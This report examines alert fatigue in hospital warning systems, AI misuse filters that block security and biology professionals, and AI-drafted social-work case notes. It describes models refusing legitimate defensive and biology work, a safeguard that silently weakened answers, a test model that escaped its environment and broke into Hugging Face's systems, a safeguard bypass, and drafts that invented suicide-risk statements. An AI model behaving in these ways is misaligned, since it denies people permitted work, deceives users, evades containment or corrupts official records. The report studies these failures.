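*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) covers the time pressure that the New York records left out. It draws on interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites, held between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors said they clicked through more alerts on ward rounds, on after-hours shifts and at the end of the day. One said alert fatigue came in waves when tasks had built up. They also complained about repetition, and said the number of alerts was a problem mainly when the alerts were irrelevant, repetitive or arrived several at once. The interviews are consistent with the New York records on this point.

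The doctors described three different experiences, all called alert fatigue. Sometimes they didn't notice an alert. Sometimes they recognised it from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, which many considered efficient and not tiring. Sometimes they read it properly and found it hard work to understand. A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may therefore be worn out or may simply have recognised it. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times are not enough to measure fatigue.

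A doctor who recognised an alert by its shape could confuse an allergy warning with a drug-interaction warning, because the two often looked alike. Some of the doctors had seen colleagues prescribe medicines to which patients were allergic.

New doctors also watched senior colleagues sigh and click alerts away, and learned to see alerts as an inconvenience. When a senior doctor had told them to prescribe something, they tended to click past the warning because the decision wasn't theirs. Alerts sent to a whole team got less attention because everyone could leave them to someone else. Interviewing 20 volunteers cannot show how common each habit is, and the volunteers could not report alerts they had failed to notice.

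The alerts in these interviews seem to have come from fixed rules, not AI. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses about AI alerts at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The hospital was gradually introducing software that scored patients' risk of getting worse and reordered nurses' task lists. The nurses read short scenarios, such as one in which the software rates a stable patient as high-risk, and said how likely they would be to dismiss or change the recommendation.

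Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly linked to an intention to override. On a scale from 8 to 40, intention averaged 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high fatigue. The midpoint is 24, so even the high-fatigue group leaned, on average, towards not overriding. Alert fatigue was linked to this intention partly through moral distress, the strain of being unable to do what one believes is right, and this indirect link was weaker in teams where nurses felt safe to speak up.

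The survey measured what nurses said they would do, and the hospital had no logs of what they did. Fewer than one in five had received formal training on any of the AI tools, so many answers may reflect general attitudes to AI. Some of the link between alert fatigue and what nurses said they would do also comes from overlap between the questions. The alert-fatigue questionnaire included the statement "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them", and a nurse who agrees with that will probably also expect to dismiss alerts in the scenarios.

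### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021).

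Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

Many of those 843 patients did not need the alert, because their doctors had already acted. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor who investigated every flagged patient would have found one of these 183 for every 38 patients examined. At five minutes per examination, finding each one would have taken more than three hours.

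The developer's own tests had given much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan team thought Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis was imprecise, though one of the researchers did not consider the analysis wrong. The model's performance also varied between hospitals. A common measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The Michigan team found 63%, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites results from 47% to 83%.

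The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have been part of the problem. An order could raise the score and trigger an alert about an infection the doctor already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 53% when the test used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. According to the same commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

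Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and the last column of the table counts every score above the threshold as an alert.

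| | Patients with sepsis | Other patients wrongly flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 21 |

This is a clear improvement on the first version, where only 7% to 14% of flagged patients had sepsis at the same 60% setting. But at every site, at least 74% of flagged patients still did not have sepsis. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, but flags there were right more often than at Michigan because the model wrongly flagged far fewer of the patients without sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot predict its false alarms from another hospital's results, and Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own test.

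The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria before the model could give a reliable score, which in the first hour requires a blood count. At Michigan, these were 30% of sepsis patients. With them included, the model would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. About one in ten of the sepsis patients in the study died in hospital, so missed cases matter as much as false alarms. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

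### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

None of these figures measure whether an alert helps patients. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied this for their own model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which asks a clinician to assess each flagged patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

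This comparison cannot prove that the alert saved lives, because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly and may have favoured patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat. A well-staffed ward will also do many things sooner, including answering alerts. Statistical adjustment can't account for all of these differences, because hospitals don't record them all. TREWS had also flagged every patient in the analysis, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones rather than hospitals with and without the alert.

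*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. That is plausible, since an alert that fits into clinicians' routines is easier to answer. But as the commentary acknowledges, TREWS and the Epic model also differ in their training data, what they predict and the support hospitals gave them.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence, but they are scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review from 2025, covers 11 studies, only three of which measured effects on care rather than accuracy alone. One of the three was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With the machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department, compared with about 60% under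 standard care. At three hours, the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. The alert sped up treatment, which is a necessary step towards saving lives, but faster treatment alone does not show that it saved any.

### Nurses who telephoned the doctors

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the warnings went to nurses first, and the nurses alerted the doctors. The hospital's system, Sepsis Watch, uses a model that predicts whether a patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), the model drew on 42,000 hospital stays and updates its predictions every hour. A web application lists the patients and their risk. Rapid response nurses, who usually help patients who suddenly get worse, watched the list and telephoned the emergency doctors.

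*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) describes a six-month pilot in an emergency department with about 80,000 visits a year, or roughly 220 a day. An average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk, so the nurses had around 21 patients a day to consider, few enough to look at each one.

The arrangement put a nurse's judgement between the model and the doctor. A doctor can close a pop-up without reading it, but has to answer a colleague who phones. The nurse could check the patient's record before calling and choose a moment when the doctor could listen. The nurses drew on their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules, according to *Disruption and Repair* by Data & Society, a research institute that studied the project.

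In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the nurses making those calls had to work around the professional hierarchy, in which doctors are not used to a nurse from another team raising a diagnosis with them. The nurses thought about how to present a risk score so that the doctor would not take offence or dismiss it. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because the nurses were mending relationships and flows of information that the new system had disturbed. *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, an article from the same project, calls such work "consistently undervalued and often rendered invisible".

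If each of the 21 patients needed ten minutes of reading and discussion, the nurses would spend three and a half hours a day on this hidden work for Sepsis Watch. If a hospital budgets only for the software, the nurses will have to take those hours from other patients or from their breaks. A hospital that copied the model without the nurses could end up with just another source of pop-ups.

The evidence for better patient outcomes at Duke is thin. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with improved care, but its figure of 62% for antibiotics within three hours dates from before the launch. The main accounts also come from people close to the project. According to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Duke Health paid for the system's development, while outside foundations funded the study of the nurses' work. Elish, who led the discussion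 of hidden labour, also co-wrote the developers' account of the roll-out, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). Being close to the project gave Elish good access to the nurses, and it makes the criticism of the project more credible than the praise.

### Retiring, silencing and redirecting alerts

The simplest remedy for alert fatigue is to switch off alerts that nobody needs. Ancker and colleagues cite a programme at a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Acceptance therefore doubled from 7% to 14%, but this does not necessarily mean that pharmacists paid more attention. If they accept 7 of 100 alerts and the hospital retires 50 of those they always override, they will accept 7 of 50, or 14%, without reading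 any alert more carefully. The programme would still have saved them time. To show that attention had improved, the hospital would need to know whether pharmacists accepted more of the alerts it kept.

Hospitals can also silence repeated alerts, though the New York records suggest this is safer for some alerts than for others. After a clinician had overridden a drug alert once, the chance of overriding it again for the same patient was 99.9%, so silencing the repeats would have changed about one decision in a thousand. For reminders about recommended care, the chance was 87.9%, which means clinicians accepted about one in eight repeats. A patient who refuses a vaccine in March, for example, may agree to it in October. Silencing repeated reminders would therefore lose some useful care, though leaving a longer gap between them might not.

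Any rule that silences repeat sepsis alerts needs a time limit, because a patient can become seriously ill within hours. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule under which each alert silences further ones for eight hours. Without the rule, a patient whose score stayed above the threshold for that long would set off 32 alerts, one every 15 minutes. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it could not make the model more accurate, and most flagged patients still did not have sepsis.

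Another option is to redirect alerts to someone else, as Duke and at least one other hospital have done. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency-department system that sends its alerts to nurses, who decide whether to tell a doctor. Emergency doctors may have 15 to 20 patients at once and can easily miss a message that appears only when they open the right record, while nurses open records all the time. The nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, so doctors heard about fewer of them, each from a colleague who thought it worth raising. Patients were more likely to receive timely antibiotics when the nurse had passed the alert on, and deaths from sepsis fell after the system was introduced.

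As with TREWS, the nurses probably passed on the clearer cases, which may partly explain the faster treatment. The hospital would also need to audit a sample of the 45% of alerts that the nurses withheld, as with chest X-rays that AI clears alone. Nurses who grow tired of false alarms may start to withhold warnings that doctors should hear, and the doctors will have no way of noticing.

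## Model refusals that send security and biology researchers to other tools

Security researchers and biologists who use the most capable AI models often can't override a misuse filter the way a doctor can click past a hospital alert. The developer runs the filter on every request, and if it blocks one, the user can accept a weaker model's answer, apply for special access or use another tool.

The filter is usually a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as safe and dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model. When one flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8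 answered instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and considers it far better for the user than a refusal.

The user sees a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. An analyst who uploads the log of a break-in could therefore trigger a switch even if the question is harmless. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those the biology classifier stops, even when the model has produced nothing. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on the classifiers.

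### Complaints about Fable 5

Security professionals complained within a day of Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security start-up, said that programmers who asked for secure code got a weaker model because the filter mistook good engineering for security work. He still thought it was sensible to start with a strict filter and relax it later.

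Biologists had similar trouble. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reports that Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling got a fallback at the start of almost every session, including one whose only input was "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said the filter flagged the word "cancer". Another user could not get help with a CV for a security job. The day after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the safeguards too strict.

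Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened some answers about building advanced AI models without the user's knowledge. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon promised to make these interventions visible and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Without a notice, users may rely on a weakened answer instead of looking for help elsewhere.

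### How often the filters fire

Anthropic said at the launch that the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all Fable 5 users, most of whom never ask about malware or viruses. If 3% of sessions involved security or biology, the filters could have interrupted every one of them and still stayed below 5%. The figure also doesn't show how many flagged requests were harmless. If attackers are rare, most flagged requests probably were harmless, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false.

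*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often older models refused people doing real defensive work. It analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although every request served a legitimate defence. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening (closing off a system's weak points), but none of those to analyse logs.

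The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. A further test on the same tasks suggested that mentioning authorisation accounted for most of the gap, perhaps because attackers also claim to have permission. Professionals naturally respond to a refusal by explaining why their work is legitimate, which may therefore have made further refusals more likely.

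These percentages don't apply to Fable 5. Campbell and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, counting vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. But the refusal rate ranged from zero to more than 40% depending on the task, which shows that an average can hide large differences between tasks.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

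Anthropic made the security filter stricter before later relaxing it. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

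Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block certain requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

At launch, Fable 5's biology filter blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks, where a request goes to another model, by about 85% in the company's tests. People could then ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and clinicians got more help. Research biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to another model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

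By then the other model was Claude Opus 5, which has no biology fallback of its own. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Opus 5 a score of 61 and Fable 5 a score of 60 on a general index of AI ability. A biologist who mainly needs help with writing or statistics may lose little from the switch. The loss is greater in biology itself, where Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous.

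Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people using the programming tool Claude Code should expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security filter. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable users search for software vulnerabilities. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, may have noticed little improvement, because the filter still redirects penetration testing and requests to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

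Fable 5.2, the latest version, still has filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares it with Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the filters. The gap is small, but the test covers science broadly. Anthropic published only the Mythos scores for its cybersecurity tests, so security professionals cannot see how much the filters reduce Fable's performance in their field.

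### Access for verified professionals

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 to check the identity of professionals whose work its models were blocking, and divided it into three levels in October. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
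| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants need a paid account. Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must confirm that they meet certain security standards. Approved users get looser filters on the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but may still meet some blocks. Anthropic keeps their data by default to watch for misuse.

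AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked one morning and had access that afternoon, though this was under the earlier, single-level programme. For people who only defend systems, Defense Access resolves much of the June criticism. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access, which disadvantages freelance penetration testers. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and recent evidence of client work. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access.

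OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and in April 2026 it restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and applying to Anthropic's.

Biologists without an institutional account have a harder time getting access. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan describes paying for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's system blocked a question about acidity inside virus-infected cells and referred the virologist to Trusted Access, which required applying through an organisational account. An American doctoral student in immunology had already given OpenAI an ID but could not apply as an individual either. The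 student suggested a yearly check of transcripts, grants and publications. These are the users' own descriptions of the rules, but their situation is common because many academics pay for their own software.

Anthropic's counterpart for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, had enrolled its first participants by August. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of American organisations could use it. Anthropic now invites life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, but it describes the users it has admitted as vetted organisations.

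Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares verification with the identity checks that banks make before opening an account. The comparison is only partly fair, because American law requires banks to make those checks, while AI developers largely write their own rules. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that this lets a few companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

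### Moves to open-weight models

The best-known case of a professional team changing models comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing without its usual guardrails escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says that Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate and the model refused. The requests contained real attack commands as evidence of the break-in.

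Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Talos says the change delayed the response. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* says the new model cut days of work to hours and kept stolen passwords and keys inside the company. Both can be true, since the new model saved time only after the team had already lost some before the switch. Hugging Face now advises defenders to test their own model and have it ready before an attack.

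The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a filter can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but it is a single case at an unusual company. As Talos notes, Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it could switch faster than most organisations. The biologists' evidence is weaker. In the OpenAI thread, the virologist mentions having to switch to "other AI services" without naming any, and a diabetes researcher plans to return to Claude, which is not open-weight. Lawfare reports that vulnerability researchers are getting better at using open-weight models, but this doesn't show that they turned to them because of refusals. None of these sources includes a count of the professionals who have left.

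Open-weight models can have safeguards too. In the student competition, the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers can also limit what a model learns. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A defender who downloaded an open-weight model trained without such tasks would avoid Anthropic's filter, but the model might have weaker security skills, which showing an ID would not restore.

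### The dispute over strict filters

Developers cannot see who is typing, and the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. In biology, beneficial research can involve the same dangerous materials as weapons work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A state weapons programme can describe its work as ordinary research. Anthropic also argues that releasing Fable 5 with a broad filter gave everyone else access weeks or months sooner than waiting for a precise one would have.

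The possible harm from misuse justifies many wrongful blocks. If each one wastes ten minutes, a million of them waste about 167,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. An engineered epidemic would be far worse. But wrongful blocks can also hurt people if they delay a vaccine or let an intruder stay longer in a hospital's network, and they are justified only if the filter prevents some of the harm from misuse.

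Professionals doubt that refusals stop attackers. Filters slow down people who follow the rules, while attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them. Talos says that state-sponsored hackers did this after losing access to commercial models. The security expert Bruce Schneier expects guardrails to fail in the long term for the same reason. But he also gives developers one of their better arguments for filters in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. People who train for years as doctors or engineers learn a code of ethics along with the skill, but AI gives the ability to people without that training. A filter on the easiest tools to use might stop some of them, even if it doesn't stop an expert.

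The benefit of a filter therefore depends largely on how far the filtered model is ahead of the best unfiltered one. If attackers can get the same help from a free model, the filter mainly burdens defenders. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but offers no measurements.

In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and concluded that the breach had exposed nothing dangerous. The finding also means that Fable 5's filter was meant to block work that anyone could do with a free model. Anthropic defends this as part of the safety margin, since someone who gets past the edge of the filter still hasn't reached the dangerous abilities behind it. That defence is reasonable for abilities that only the strongest models have, but it doesn't establish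 how wide the margin needs to be.

### Figures that developers could publish

Anthropic has not published how often professionals were interrupted before the 60% and 85% reductions. A 60% cut could take a malware analyst from 50 interrupted sessions in 100 to 20, or from five to two. Outsiders have trouble measuring the rate themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model.

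Developers could use the verification programmes to better measure how often their filters block legitimate work. A developer could run its public filter in the background on requests from verified professionals, without blocking anything, and have outside experts judge a sample of the requests it flags. If the filter would have stopped 300 of 1,000 requests from malware analysts, and the experts judged 290 of those harmless, the filter would be wrongly blocking 29% of their requests. People who apply for verification have probably had more trouble than most, so the rate would be too high for professionals in general. Publishing it by type of work would still show which kinds of work the filter wrongly blocks most often.

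Campbell and colleagues also want developers to report how refusals affect the finished work and whether models take proper account of a user's authorisation. Talos advises organisations to track their own refusal rates, which would help show how often a block leads staff to change models. Independent testers would have to give the blocked tasks to both the unfiltered frontier model and the best open-weight model to find out how much the filters hinder attackers. The developer could relax the filter at little risk for tasks the open-weight model does equally well, but the case for making professionals prove who they are is much stronger for tasks where that model falls far behind.

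## Social workers checking AI-written case notes

Social workers who use AI note-taking tools get a complete, fluent draft and must find the mistakes in it before it enters someone's official record. The draft may describe a child's home life or an adult's ability to live alone, and a court may later rely on it.

### From the recording to the official record

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English local authorities are piloting these tools. The software records a meeting, transcribes it and summarises the transcript in a standard template.

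Social workers at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland use Magic Notes, a product of the company Beam, to draft case notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, explained the process at a webinar in February 2026 (CELCIS transcript, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*). A social worker records the conversation with a phone placed on the table. Magic Notes transcribes it, then fills in a template that the worker picks. The worker then has to edit the note, take responsibility for it and copy it into the council's case system. Magic Notes cannot write to that system itself, and Morgan would refuse to use it if it could.

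The template affects what ends up in the note. Morgan often uses one for general meetings that keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while the one for formal supervision leaves them out. The council also gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to imitate.

Lancashire County Council uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant, in much the same way. Potter (2026) reports in *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* that staff record their visit notes in Microsoft Teams, Copilot turns them into structured case documents, and staff review the result. Staff used to take notes during the visit, then enter the same information into several systems.

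Some councils are considering software that would move the finished note into the official record automatically. Others want to keep the AI tool and the record system separate, because having to paste the note across gives the worker a moment to check it. But pasting takes a few seconds, and workers can do it without reading the note.

### Why councils adopted the tools quickly

Social workers spend most of their time at a computer or on paperwork. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for England's Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week. They spent 29 of those hours on that work and 11 face to face with children and families. In a larger survey from 2023, nearly 65% said they could not finish their work in their contracted hours.

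Dumfries and Galloway had trouble recruiting and keeping social workers, and its children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. Morgan considered hiring more administrators, but the council would have had to cut frontline jobs to pay for them. It tried Magic Notes instead, starting with an adult protection team that had many vacancies. Morgan reports that the tool saved up to nine hours a week.

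Other councils made similar choices. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one transcription tool in 2025. Parker, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, says tight resources encouraged councils to run light pilots and sometimes to simplify their purchasing procedures. The tools appealed to councils because they were short of staff, which also meant they had fewer people to test them.

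Some staff don't use the tool even after the council has bought it. Morgan made training compulsory but left use voluntary, partly because some staff were sceptical. The council trained 1,100 people, and 300 of them were using the tool regularly about nine months into the roll-out.

### The Ada Lovelace interviews

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study of these tools, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. Its researchers held 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, mostly with social workers, and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. They also spoke to senior managers who buy and evaluate the tools, and to experts from industry and universities.

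Most of the social workers liked the tools. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said at the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Some were finishing work at five o'clock for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. One used the time she saved to keep in touch with children by WhatsApp and ask about their day at school, in addition to the contact the law required.

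Neurodivergent and disabled staff could benefit even more. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on their legal rights to care, says in its summary of the study that the tools could transform these workers' access to the job. A council that withdrew the tools because of errors would therefore take away something some employees need.

The same social workers described serious errors. One removed a passage about symptoms of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the meeting, before the draft reached the council's system. Other drafts misspelt names or named the wrong people. Some focused on the weather or a family's pets when the social worker wanted a record of how the parents' arguments distressed a child. Another social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

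The time people spent checking drafts varied widely. Some spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the draft into the system. CASCAIDr mentions others who took an hour, and Parker says some spent hours. Bruff had heard from social workers who checked every line and saved no time.

Some social workers also chose not to use the tools with adults who had paranoia or schizophrenia, or with children who had been through police interviews and could be uncomfortable with a recording device. They had good professional reasons for this, which a council that counts only usage would miss.

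### What the interviews can establish

The interviews show that these errors happen and that checking varies, but they cannot establish an error rate, because people can only report the mistakes they notice and those who check less will notice fewer. No interviewee believed that errors had got through in their own records, though some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work.

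Suppose 30 social workers have each used a tool for 200 notes, or 6,000 in all, and in interviews they recall three invented statements about risk. The error rate appears to be one in 2,000. But the interviews would sound the same if only three of the workers checked their notes carefully and those three found all the errors. The rate would then be one in 200, because only their 600 notes should be counted.

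The researchers spoke mainly to people who had used the tools, so they heard less from social workers who had refused to try them. They also did not compare the AI notes with notes social workers wrote themselves. Morgan said his own notes had become shorter and less detailed as he gained experience and had less time. Parker accepts that AI drafts might be as good as an overstretched social worker's notes, or better. Testing this would mean comparing both kinds of note with recordings of the same meetings.

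In a small South Korean study, *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI note-taker to four social workers who visited older people at home. Over two weeks, the workers found that it picked up information they had missed during the interviews. An AI draft can add errors, but this study suggests it can also correct a person's omissions. Four people are too few to show which effect is larger.

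### Responsibility for the note

Social workers "assume full responsibility" for the AI tools, according to the study quoted on the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* page. Developers and councils depend on this, because a draft only counts as a record once the worker has signed it off. Social workers mostly accept the duty as part of their professional ethics.

There is a good argument for having social workers check the notes, because they were in the room and are often the only people who can tell that a fluent sentence about suicidal thoughts is false. But they have little control over the risk of such errors, because they don't choose the AI model, can't test it and often don't choose the tool. According to Parker, even the councils that buy the tools have no detailed figures comparing their accuracy or bias.

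Some faults are almost impossible to find by checking one note at a time. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. If a tool tended to describe women's care needs in milder words than men's, each note could look reasonable to the worker who signs it, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared hundreds of notes. Checking individual notes is the wrong safeguard for this kind of fault, and the council or the developer is better placed to look for it.

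The public seems to trust social workers' checks a lot. At the webinar, Meers described an experiment in which carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool summarised the meeting and the social worker checked the summary. The third version had an AI summary but didn't mention a check, and ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure. Participants rated the checked AI version higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the assessor had enough information for a fair decision, but lower on some other measures, including privacy and treating the client as a person.

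Participants were reacting to the statement that a social worker had checked the summary. They could not tell whether the check had taken two minutes or an hour, and a family whose council gives the same assurance cannot tell either.

### How a 40-minute saving shrinks

Councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time is saved. CASCAIDr lists the usual measures as hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and waiting lists. Some councils also ask about staff wellbeing or the quality of records. Bruff described a few in-depth evaluations that involved people with experience of care, but many councils could not afford these.

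Suppose a social worker needs 60 minutes to write up a visit by hand. With the tool, choosing a template, adding a professional opinion and filing the note take 20 minutes, which saves 40 minutes before any checking. The table shows how much time someone who writes ten notes a week still saves after checking them.

| Time spent checking each note | Saving per note | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|
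| None | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 38 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 40 minutes | None | None |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes lost | 3 hours 20 minutes lost |

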